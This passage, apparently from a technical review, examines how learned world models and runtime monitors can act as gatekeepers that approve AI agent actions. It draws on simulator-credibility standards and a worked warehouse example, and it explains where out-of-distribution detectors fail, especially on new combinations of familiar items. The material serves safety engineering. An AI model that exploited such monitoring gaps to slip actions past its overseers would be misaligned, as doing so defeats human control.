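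Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested new combinations by rearranging familiar objects into new levels. The new version of Montezuma's Revenge had more enemies and ladders and a different map. The researchers also measured the effect of hard constraints, which are learned rules that exclude physically impossible scenes.

| Montezuma's Revenge | Original level | Rearranged level |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, with constraints | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
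| Successful attempts, without constraints | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Next observation correct, with constraints | 31% | 43% |
| Next observation correct, without constraints | 30% | 43% |

The model was about as accurate on the rearranged level as on the original, so there is little sign of a compositional gap, but its accuracy was low on both. The agent succeeded in only about half of the nine attempts, so its score of 100 on each level in the paper's main results does not mean that it always succeeded. The constraints hardly changed the model's accuracy, yet the agent succeeded about twice as often with them. Nine attempts are too few to rule out chance.

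The agent lost at Pong by about 12 points on average, and by about 14 in a version with three balls and three opponents. An agent that plays at random loses by about 20. The method also needs a list of objects with their positions and velocities, and the rules about an object are useless if the object detector misses it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch the detector by hand for each game.

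Later systems address other limits. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a method for learning the rules of an environment with random events, where the agent has only one life to explore and no human guidance. Each rule applies only under certain conditions, so the method learns from an event by adjusting only the rules that applied to it.

A language model can also write the program from a description of the rules instead of learning them from data. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec et al., 2026) tests this with OpenWorld, a framework from a project led by the company Quome. OpenWorld accepts a program if it has the right form and keeps certain stated conditions true in trial runs. A second language model can also review the code. In three simple simulated worlds, the accepted programs were exactly right in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps, while a language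 model that predicted each step separately was right in none.

This result depends on having the correct rules in writing. The checks also provide less assurance than the word "verified" suggests. When a small language model wrote the programs, all of them passed OpenWorld's checks, although none handled every branch of the rules correctly. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that the checks establish only that a program runs and respects the stated conditions, not that its rules are right. For example, a warehouse program could keep every stock count above zero and still omit the fire alarm.

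A world model written as a program by a language model could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. The audit has to be repeated for each environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes programs as verifiable and reusable but specific to one environment, and learned models as accurate but hard to verify. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a learned model, argues that writing programs is impractical for domains such as search engines and live external tools. Many software agents work in these domains.

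### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex, for example because of chaotic dynamics, to model accurately enough. They do, however, doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

The guarantee from formal verification can include uncertainty about the world model. This works if the uncertainty is known, but nobody can reliably quantify the uncertainty from an interaction that nobody has considered.

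They also argue that an AI would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to pose a serious danger to humanity, and that if it can predict the world well enough to do this, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an AI can succeed with accurate predictions about its own plan, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers every relevant harm. The AI's knowledge may also take a form that people can't audit. The argument also doesn't apply to a warehouse agent that causes a fire by mistake.

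Finally, they point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Testing does rely on assumptions. A self-driving car's safety record, for instance, may no longer predict its future safety if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. But tests can also reveal things that nobody thought to assume. A chemist who mixes small amounts of peroxide and paint thinner in a laboratory can discover the reaction without a rule for it. The reply is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but a weak one for replacing tests with proofs.

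The case for formal verification is stronger in bounded domains, where a proof holds only within stated operating conditions. To verify a program's translation from C to Rust, the world model has to cover only the permitted inputs and the powers of an attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials. At the other extreme, their possible applications include stabilising the climate, which would require a model of the whole climate system.

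Conservative models can extend the method to things that nobody can predict exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. In the warehouse, the operator could assume that any two chemicals may react unless a chemist has listed them as compatible. The gate would then stop the peroxide move even if nobody knew about that particular reaction, but it would also stop many harmless moves. This approach still relies on someone having thought of reactions as a kind of event.

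Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the world for signs that the model is wrong and have a backup system ready to take over. This can limit the damage when a problem develops gradually. But if the first sign of an error is a fire alarm, the backup system would take over too late to prevent the fire.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers".

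The programme has since dropped its plan to fund a team to develop AI systems that could use its verification tools. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected general AI progress to supply many of those capabilities anyway. Nora Ammann has succeeded David Dalrymple as programme director. Her revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for the team to the tools themselves. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

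The first applications will now be in cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes, but existing projects will finish as scheduled, including one that is building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. It is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA accepts further proposals through a rolling call, but expects to fund only a few.

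ARIA attributes the change to rapid AI progress and the urgency of cyber risks, not to doubts about modelling the physical world. Still, software is a good place to start, because the code being verified is itself a precise object. Ammann also cites a precedent, a programme by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. She suggests that verification in climate, epidemiology and similar fields may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

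Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions that people still have to check. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. Such a tool could help in the warehouse if it led the operator to ask what happens when two chemicals share a zone.

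## What do simulator standards require as evidence?

Proofs and failure-free trials can show how reliable a model is, but someone still has to decide whether it is reliable enough for a particular action. Engineers make this decision whenever they use a simulation in place of a crash test or test flight. They wrote most of their standards for models built from physical equations, but much of the reasoning also applies to learned models.

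### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers assess a simulation in three steps, which they abbreviate as VV&A:

- Verification checks whether the simulation matches its specification. It includes ordinary software testing as well as formal proof.
- Validation checks whether the simulation represents the real world accurately enough for its intended use.
- Accreditation is the decision by a responsible person or body to accept the simulation for a declared use.

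Suppose the invented warehouse had a hand-written simulator that assumes chilled goods spoil after an hour outside the cold zone. If a programmer typed 60 seconds instead of 60 minutes, verification should catch the mistake. If the code correctly uses 60 minutes but salmon spoils after 40, validation is needed to find the error. The operator might then accredit the simulator for planning staff shifts, where a 20-minute error makes little difference, but not for moving chilled food.

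A claim that a simulation is "validated" is incomplete without a stated use. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation by how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses, and the EU's rules on automated driving define it almost the same way.

### How much evidence is enough?

Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues report that the lack of an agreed standard of evidence had held back the use of medical device simulations, particularly with regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore worked with companies on a common approach, which ASME published in 2018 as *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40). That edition is still current. Under V&V 40, the evidence for a model should be in proportion to how much the decision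 relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.

The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a similar risk-based framework for simulations that companies submit as evidence. Lenz (2022), commenting on the earlier draft, quotes the agency's complaint that submissions often gave no clear reason to consider a model credible for its "context of use", meaning its particular role in a decision.

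Two decisions in the warehouse, with invented figures, show how this works. The learned model predicts how long a move will take. In the first case, the agent proposes to take a pallet of cardboard through zone 3. If the prediction is wrong and the pallet gets stuck, staff can retrieve it for about €15. In the second case, the agent proposes to take a pallet of chilled vaccines along the same route, and the model predicts 41 minutes outside the cold zone. If the move takes more than an hour, vaccines worth €60,000 will spoil irreversibly.

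The model and the predicted quantity are the same, but the second decision needs much stronger evidence. One way to compare the two is to allow the same expected loss per move. If the operator accepts a wrong approval in 5% of cardboard moves, the expected loss is 0.05 × €15 = €0.75. For the vaccines, the same expected loss allows a wrong approval in only

$$\frac{0.75}{60{,}000} = 0.00125\%$$

of moves, or one in 80,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough, the operator needs 59 trials without a failure for the cardboard and about 240,000 for the vaccines.

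No warehouse will run 240,000 trials with vaccines, so the operator has to rely less on the prediction. For example, a timer on the pallet could sound an alarm after 30 minutes, early enough for staff to bring the vaccines back. If this backup fails once in 1,000 moves, independently of the model's errors, the model can be wrong in up to 1.25% of moves. Showing that takes 239 trials without a model error.

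The operator then also needs evidence for the backup. Showing by trials alone that it fails less than once in 1,000 moves would take 2,995 trials without a failure, but staff can practise the rescue with an empty pallet. The operator also needs to check the assumption of independence, because a blocked aisle could both delay the vaccines and stop staff from bringing them back.

The two decisions also need different kinds of evidence. For the cardboard, comparing the model's predictions with last month's log would be enough. For the vaccines, the operator should time dummy pallets at the busiest hours and with some aisles closed, and have someone outside the development team review the results.

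### What NASA and the EU require developers to document

NASA developed its standard partly in response to the findings of the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current edition has 43 requirements, many of them about keeping records. Developers first record the model's intended use. When they finish the model, they record its permissible uses, based on its assumptions, its limits and the test results. Anyone who wants to use the model must then compare the proposed use with the permissible ones. A draft handbook from NASA (2026) gives guidance on complying with the standard.

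This procedure could prevent a common misuse. If the warehouse operator had accepted the model for cardboard and a new manager began using it for vaccines, that would be a new proposed use and need its own assessment.

NASA also distinguishes a model's limits from its domain of validation. Outside its limits, a model does not work correctly. The domain of validation is the region of inputs for which its results compare well with a referent, such as the real system, a similar system or a more detailed simulation. NASA acknowledges in the standard that people can use a model outside its domain of validation but within its limits. This is easy to do by accident with learned models, because they usually return a prediction for any input in the right format.

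Developers must also keep the data they used to build the model, a list of known defects, and the criteria for deciding when changes to the real system have made the model obsolete. A known defect does not necessarily rule out using the model, but NASA requires developers to disclose it to the people who rely on the model's results.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers can use virtual tests as evidence if they show that the simulation is credible. The assessment covers how they manage the simulation, their teams' expertise, the description of the model, the origin of the data, and verification, validation and uncertainty. As in V&V 40, the effort the assessment requires depends on the possible harm to people and on how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need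 a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest.

The manufacturer then has to:

1. Test the code and search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. Combinatorial coverage can serve as evidence for this search.
2. Estimate the numerical errors, and find out which parameters affect the results most.
3. Compare the simulation with real measurements, such as speeds, positions and the moment when braking begins, and show that the agreement meets a threshold set in advance.
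4. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, calculate its effect on the results, and add safety margins where necessary.

The manufacturer must justify the threshold for each test objective. The approval authority assesses the documentation and may run physical tests, but under the regulation it cannot replace the manufacturer's judgment of its team's expertise with its own. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking but left the credibility assessment unchanged.

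### What doesn't carry over to a learned model

V&V 40 and the FDA guidance do not cover most learned world models. ASME limits V&V 40 to physics-based models. The FDA guidance covers physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models, and does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. The NASA standard and the EU regulation define models broadly enough to include learned ones, but some of their requirements are hard to meet if people cannot read the model.

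A learned model has no stated equations to verify. Developers can check the training code, but they have no specification of what the trained network should predict about peroxide in zone 4. The EU regulation relies on verification to give some assurance that a simulation will not behave unrealistically on inputs that nobody can test. Equations can provide that assurance. If a simulator calculates braking distance from speed and friction, tests at a few speeds support the equation, and the equation covers the speeds in between. The same tests are much weaker evidence for a neural network's predictions at untested speeds, unless its designers built in a structure that justifies generalizing from the tested cases.

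Learned models also have no domain set by design. The designers of a physical simulator can state in advance where its equations apply, and developers of driving systems specify an operational design domain, which covers conditions such as road type and weather. For a learned model, the boundary depends on the training data, and nobody knows exactly where it lies. NASA's idea of a region that encloses the successful tests works well for quantities that vary smoothly. But a region drawn around tests of peroxide alone and paint thinner alone might include the two together, a combination nobody has tested.

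Retraining causes a third difficulty because it can change every parameter in a neural network and make the network worse at cases the developers did not intend to change. In a conventional simulator, engineers can replace the tyre model without changing the road model, so some old test results remain useful. The EU regulation accordingly lets manufacturers carry over results from earlier assessments. NASA expects developers to update their records whenever the model or the real system changes, and the EU regulation requires manufacturers to store every version that produced data for certification. These records identify the version behind a prediction, but they don't show that a new version is as good as the old one.

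An operator who retrained the warehouse model every month would have to repeat the 239 vaccine tests monthly, for a total of 2,868 tests a year. Testing each version on recorded moves would take less work because the outcomes are already known. But if developers keep choosing versions by their scores on the same recordings, those scores will overstate the model's accuracy.

Other requirements, including a declared use, traceable data and a list of known defects, apply to learned models with little change. The EU rules on models with random outputs are particularly useful for video models. They require manufacturers to measure how much the outputs vary and to be able to reproduce a particular run. A supervisor who sees one video of a safe outcome should know whether another run could show an accident.

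### A ladder of evidence for world models

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, adapt VV&A to world models that generate video. They are concerned that developers test a robot or a driving system inside such a model and treat success there as evidence of safety. In conventional testing, engineers use a trusted simulator to judge an untrusted system. When the simulator is a learned model, the simulator itself needs validation.

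Engineers can test a learned world model by carrying out some of the actions and comparing the results with the futures it generated. They can do the same with conventional simulators, which also produce situations that nobody has recorded. The paper's claim that nobody can measure the gap between a generated future and reality, because no recording of that future exists, is therefore too strong. The highest level of evidence in the paper requires such a comparison.

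Their argument about which actions to compare is more persuasive. Suppose the people in the training data chose action $a$ in situation $o$ with probability $\beta(a \mid o)$, and the system under test chooses it with probability $\pi(a \mid o)$. The data can support the model's predictions for that system only if

$$\pi(a \mid o) > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; \beta(a \mid o) > 0$$

People must sometimes have taken each action that the system might take. Even then, the model may have little data on rare actions. If warehouse staff took an action once in every 10,000 similar situations, a log of 50,000 such situations would contain only about five examples. Oefinger and colleagues call the lack of overlap between people's actions and the system's the action-coverage gap.

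They conclude that developers should certify a model's accuracy for the actions that the system under test selects. The same standard suits world models used to approve agent actions, because a supervisor needs an accurate prediction of what a proposed action would do, and an agent may propose actions that staff never would.

The paper sets out five levels of evidence, and a model must pass each level before it can reach the next:

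| Level | What the developer can claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Generation quality | Nothing about the validity of a verdict | Realistic and stable video |
| L1: Action-robust | Different actions produce correspondingly different outcomes | Tests of whether the video follows the commanded action |
| L2: Envelope-declared | The model's reactions are valid within stated conditions and a stated horizon | Comparison with real behaviour, and a way to detect and refuse inputs outside the conditions |
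| L3: Failure-attributable | People can tell whether the simulator or the system under test caused a failure | Records of real failures and a procedure for attributing them |
| L4: Verdict-transfer-validated | Success in simulation predicts success in reality, within the stated conditions | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

A verdict counts as evidence of safety only at L4. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2026) gives a similar ranking, from "plausible" through "controllable" to "actionable". Its top level requires a measurable improvement in decisions or learning. This is useful for building agents but does not establish how often a model misses a harmful action.

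### How two driving models scored

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower part of the ladder to two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. Each model generated a video from a commanded path, and a separate trained model estimated which manoeuvre and path the video showed.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance, a measure of visual realism (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
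| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest horizon with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better. A developer who chose between them by visual quality would have picked the worse simulator for testing a driving system. This shows that realism and accuracy can diverge, but two models are too few to show how often. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers generated Epona's videos themselves and used published ones for Vista. Both models were poor at starting and stopping, which would be a serious weakness in a system that approves emergency braking.

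The test's thresholds were lenient. To pass L1, a model only had to follow commands significantly more often than chance, so Vista passed even though about two-thirds of its videos showed the wrong manoeuvre. The horizon limit of 1.8 m is half the width of a lane, chosen so that the car would stay in its lane, but it applies to the average error over the whole interval. Because that average grew roughly in proportion to time, the error at the end of the interval was about twice as large. For both models, the error at the stated horizon was therefore about 3.4 m, nearly a full lane, although some of it may be along the road rather than across it.

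The horizon test also measured only how long each video followed the commanded path, so it did not show whether the model's physics were right. Neither model completed L2, because the researchers did not check the predictions against real dynamics or test whether the system could reject unfamiliar inputs.

The ladder is mostly a proposal. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order. They also say that general methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs do not yet exist, and that the records of real failures needed for L3 are scarce.

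The ladder needs two changes before operators can use it for approvals. L0 makes sense for a video generator, but a model that predicts the warehouse's stock records in text doesn't need to produce realistic images. L4 is too weak for approving single actions. A model could correctly rank ten warehouse agents by overall success and still miss every dangerous pair of chemicals, because those pairs hardly affect the totals. An operator would also need to measure risk recall on harmful actions.

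### Safeguards that depend on the use

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. VBench, for example, measures visual quality and smoothness but not whether a scene obeys physical laws. Newer benchmarks test physical common sense or simulated robot tasks, but a model with weak physical reasoning can still score well on them. The Flip Test results support the brief's conclusion, since no video model tested could reliably tell apart similar scenes with opposite outcomes.

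The brief also warns against using the same world model to train a system and to test it. If the model underestimates the risk of skidding in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and then pass a test that contains the same error. The same can happen when an operator uses one model both to plan an agent's actions and to approve them.

Zhang and colleagues would base safeguards on where and how a model is deployed rather than on its type. The warehouse model would then face light requirements for cardboard and strict ones for vaccines, as it would under V&V 40. They distinguish renderers, which generate images, from simulators, which model how a world behaves, and planners, which choose actions. But new systems combine these functions, so developers could easily avoid or outgrow rules written for one category.

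The brief recommends that existing safety regimes keep requiring rigorous field tests until better measurement methods exist. It also calls for independent evaluators to choose the test conditions, because a vendor can make a weak system look strong by selecting favourable ones. This goes further than the EU regulation, under which the manufacturer selects the scenarios for validating its simulation. The brief also recommends a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did, and describes human oversight as essential where the stakes are highest.

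The brief discloses that HAI has received funding from Nvidia and Google, and that its co-author Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs, a company that builds world models. These interests are relevant to its argument that rigid regulation would be premature, though its finding about benchmarks is unfavorable to the industry. The brief focuses on the physical world and contains little that applies to software agents that delete files or change permissions.

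Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the brief's ideas into additions to an existing set of principles for AI oversight. Operators would have to validate a model before its predictions control machinery, feed into decisions about safety or underpin a certificate on which other people depend. The additions fall under five principles:

- Fidelity: validate the learned environment for its intended use.
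- Safety: test in the real world before deployment, and ensure safe behaviour in conditions that the model omits or gets wrong.
- Metrics: measure physical validity, transfer to real conditions, and performance near the limits of the model's competence.
- Accountability: record perceptions, inferred states, actions, model versions and human interventions.
- Security: protect the training data, sensors and simulator from tampering.

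The post claims that these principles establish what evidence is sufficient, but it gives no error rates, sample sizes or test procedures. The principles work better as a list of questions for an operator, including who approved the evidence and who can stop the deployment. The safety principle is the hardest to satisfy. In the warehouse, the system would have to recognise that peroxide beside paint thinner is unfamiliar before the supervisor relies on a confident prediction to approve the move.

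## How is an operating envelope set and enforced?

A system can detect that an action is unfamiliar only if someone has specified what counts as familiar. Developers of automated vehicles and aircraft define this with an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which they intend a system to work. An operating envelope for a world model serves the same purpose but must cover more kinds of conditions.

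### Design domains on the road and in the air

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), specifies a hierarchy of terms and a format for writing an operational design domain (ODD). It applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions. It does not cover basic test procedures for those conditions or ways to monitor them on the road, so it helps a developer describe an operating envelope but not set or enforce one.

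In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component inside it. The ODD is usually narrower and may include extra conditions, such as the brightness of a camera image. Developers must provide ways to monitor the ODD in operation and to detect inputs unlike the training data.

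Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, applied this guidance to a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A learned detector looked for people on the landing site, and the drone had to abort the landing if it found any. The team chose these limits from the available training data and engineering judgment:

| Condition | Whole drone | Learned detector |
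|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

The drone can therefore fly safely at 80 m, but nobody should rely on its detector there. Similarly, an agent in the invented warehouse may be able to make moves that its world model cannot predict.

EASA's guidance is not yet binding. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, adding advanced automation and techniques such as reinforcement learning, and took comments on it until August. It has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to define these domains in practice.

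### Why ranges are not enough

A list of ranges can include situations that nobody has tested. If the training flights were fast only at high altitude, a fast flight at 20 m would be within the speed and altitude ranges but unlike anything in the data. EASA addresses this by letting the range of one condition depend on the value of another, and it expects subject experts to review these dependencies.

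Dependent ranges work for quantities such as speed and altitude, but not for peroxide and paint thinner, which don't lie on a scale where a tester could try both ends and infer what happens in between. Moving the peroxide could satisfy every limit on weight, temperature and distance and still close the zone.

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) write that developers of road vehicles build an operational design domain from scenarios, whereas their own approach for aviation starts from the data. Starting from the data suits a learned world model better, because the model's competence depends on its training data. But the description of the data has to include which values occurred together, as well as how often each one occurred.

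An envelope for a world model therefore needs at least six entries besides the usual ranges. The warehouse entries here are invented:

| Entry | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Entities | The 20 listed kinds of item and the 6 zones |
| Rules | The 5 handling rules, as they stood on the test date |
| Permitted combinations | Those that passed the tests |
| Kinds of action | Moving one pallet, but not splitting or repacking it |
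| Horizon | One move ahead |
| Model version | Version 4 |

Each entry in the envelope prevents a particular mistake. If the kinds of action were left out, for example, the agent could repack a crate of glassware based on tests that covered only moving it. If the rules and their date were left out, the envelope would stay the same after customs officers changed the conditions for clearance.

### Setting the envelope in seven steps

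The operator can set the envelope in this order. All the numbers are invented.

1. **State the decision and the tolerable rate of missed risk.** The decision is whether a single move may go ahead. The operator accepts a missed risk in at most 0.1% of approved moves.
2. **List the factors.** Item, zone and rule give 600 combinations. These leave out what is already in the zone, and including every possible neighbour would make the table far larger. The operator instead excludes any move that brings two chemicals together, unless a chemist has listed them as compatible.
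3. **Test.** The operator runs ten trials on each of 480 combinations. Of the 4,800 trials, 96 are harmful moves, and the model flags them all.
4. **Mark each combination.** The operator marks 480 as tested. Another 90 are untested, but every pair of factors in them appeared in some test. The last 30 contain an untested pair, because nobody could try six of the items in one particular zone each, and each of those six pairs occurs with five rules.
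5. **Set the longest horizon.** For predictions two moves ahead, the model misses 9 risks in 4,800 trials, or 0.19%. This is above the limit, so the envelope allows predictions only one move ahead.
6. **Choose the response at the boundary.** Outside the envelope, the system can refuse the move, refer it to a person, or switch to a safer action.
7. **Fix what triggers a new validation.** The triggers include a new model version, a new item, a changed rule and a missed risk.

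The marks in step 4 represent different grades of evidence. Testing all their pairs would cover the 90 pair-tested combinations only if no fault involved more than two factors, which is not a safe assumption for a learned model. The 30 combinations with an untested pair would not be covered even if that assumption held.

A combination that has been tested may still have a high rate of missed risks. If there are no missed risks in 4,800 trials, ten in each of 480 combinations, the operator can be 95% confident that the average rate is below about 0.06%, provided that use is spread evenly across the combinations. For any single combination, ten clean trials show only that the rate is below about 26%, at the same level of confidence.

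Step 5 has to include the check that turns a prediction into a verdict. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) studied safety prediction for camera-driven cars, using a world model to forecast future images and a separate evaluator to judge whether they are safe. Over long horizons, the forecast images can drift from those the evaluator was trained on, which makes its risk estimates unreliable even if it does well on real images.

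### What to do with the untested combinations

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 moves a year. Of these, 9,800 are tested combinations, 150 are pair-tested, and 50 contain an untested pair. The operator guesses that the model would miss a risk in 1% of the pair-tested moves and 6% of those with an untested pair. A harmful move costs €4,000 on average, refusing a move costs €100 in delays, and referring one to a specialist costs €30. The specialist stops nine in ten of the harmful moves that the model missed.

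| Policy for the 200 moves outside the tested group | Referrals | Harmful moves carried out | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all on the model's prediction | 0 | 4.5 | €18,000 |
| Approve pair-tested, refer the rest | 50 | 1.8 | €8,700 |
| Refer all | 200 | 0.45 | €7,800 |
| Refer pair-tested, refuse the rest | 150 | 0.15 | €10,100 |
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 | €20,000 |

Referring all 200 moves is the cheapest policy, but only just. If $c$ is the cost of a referral, $r$ is the share of missed risks that the specialist stops, and $L$ is the loss from a harmful move, a referral is worth its cost when the rate of missed risk $p$ satisfies

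$$p > \frac{c}{rL} = \frac{30}{0.9 \times 4{,}000} \approx 0.83\%$$

Nobody has measured the rate for pair-tested moves, and the guess of 1% is barely above this threshold, so a slightly lower rate would change which policy is cheaper. At 0.5%, approving those moves and referring only the other 50 would cost €5,700, compared with €7,500 for referring all 200.

Showing with 95% confidence that the average rate of missed risks is below 0.83% would take 358 trials, drawn at random from pair-tested moves, with no missed risks. Showing that it is below the operator's own limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 such trials. In either case, one combination could still have a much higher rate than the average.

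The operator should apply the limit from step 1 to each group separately, because one group can exceed the limit even when the combined rate meets it. The tested moves have at most about 6 expected missed risks, and approving the pair-tested moves would add 1.5. The total would be less than 0.08% of all approved moves, which meets the limit, but the expected rate among the pair-tested moves would be ten times the limit.

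Approval depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. For a pallet of vaccines worth €60,000, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.056%, so the operator might approve a pair-tested combination when the load is cardboard but refer it when the load is vaccines.

A referral helps most when the specialist uses other evidence, such as a chemical safety sheet, instead of rereading the model's prediction. Similarly, EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but does need it if people rely on the tool for safety without that check.

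### How a system notices that it has left the envelope

With an **explicit list**, the system looks up the item, zone, rules, kind of action and model version in a table before each approval. The lookup is exact and takes little compute, and people can inspect the reason for a referral. But the list contains only the factors people thought to include, and the lookup depends on correct records. If someone has labelled the peroxide drum "cleaning supplies", the system will check the wrong row.

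Lists are also hard to use when the input is an image, so Torens and colleagues checked summary measures instead. Their monitor compared the brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of complexity) and edges of each camera image with fixed limits and with the distribution in the training images. These checks can reject dark or blurred images, but they would not reject a sharp, well-lit photograph of two chemicals that had never shared a zone.

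**Distance from the training data.** A detector can convert each case into a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$ and measure how far it is from the nearest training case $x_i$:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x_i) \rVert$$

If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system asks for approval. Developers usually set the threshold so that only a few familiar cases exceed it. As a related safeguard, the planner in *Pixels to Proofs* stayed within a region covering 90% of its calibration states.

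For a world model, $x$ has to include the proposed action, because a familiar picture of a warehouse aisle can accompany a very unfamiliar command. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) notes that the usual detection methods mainly detect changes in static inputs and don't account for how the future depends on the agent's actions.

**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. If developers train it only on familiar cases, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. However, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for agents that learn by trial and error, warns that a powerful autoencoder can sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs well.

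**Disagreement among several models.** Developers can train $M$ copies of the world model from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions $\hat{s}^{(m)}$ vary around the mean $\bar{s}$:

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat{s}^{(m)}(x) - \bar{s}(x) \rVert^2$$

The copies often disagree more where they have little data. But *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, explains that the method makes no direct comparison with the training data. Copies that have learned nearly the same thing will agree even when they are all wrong. In the peroxide case, every copy learns from a log in which each chemical was harmless by itself, so all of them may predict that the zone will stay open.

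**Checks of past predictions.** The system can also store each prediction, compare it with the outcome, and become more cautious after a run of errors. One way is to keep a count in which older errors matter less:

$$C_t = \sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i \, e_{t-i}$$

Here $e_{t-i}$ is 1 if the prediction $i$ steps ago had a large error and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an error 13 steps ago counts about half as much as a new one.

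Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found that a small world model had a signal like this count in its internal state without being trained to. He used the signal to choose up to 30% of steps on which to check a real observation instead of relying on the model. The signal caught 4 and 30 percentage points more of the surprising steps than a threshold on reconstruction error did on two control tasks, and 8 points fewer on a third. A threshold on how surprising the latest observation was under the model did as well or better on two of the three tasks, so the benefit of the longer memory was uneven.

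This kind of check can reveal that the environment has changed, but it cannot prevent the first accident with a new combination, because there are no past errors to count. It also provides no information about refused moves, since nobody sees what they would have done.

### Why new combinations of familiar parts escape detection

Many detectors judge the parts of a case separately and add up the results. Such a detector assigns the peroxide case the score

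$$s(\text{peroxide}, \text{thinner}) = s(\text{peroxide}, \text{none}) + s(\text{none}, \text{thinner}) - s(\text{none}, \text{none})$$

All three cases on the right are familiar. If their scores are similar and low, the new case will have a low score too. Like an additive model of the damage, the detector fails because it has no term for the two chemicals together.

Distance can also fail when familiar items appear in a new combination. Suppose the log contains peroxide next to cardboard, and cardboard next to paint thinner. A move that puts peroxide next to paint thinner differs from each of these by one item. A threshold that allows one changed item will let the move through, and a stricter one will refer every new pair, including harmless ones such as tape next to gloves.

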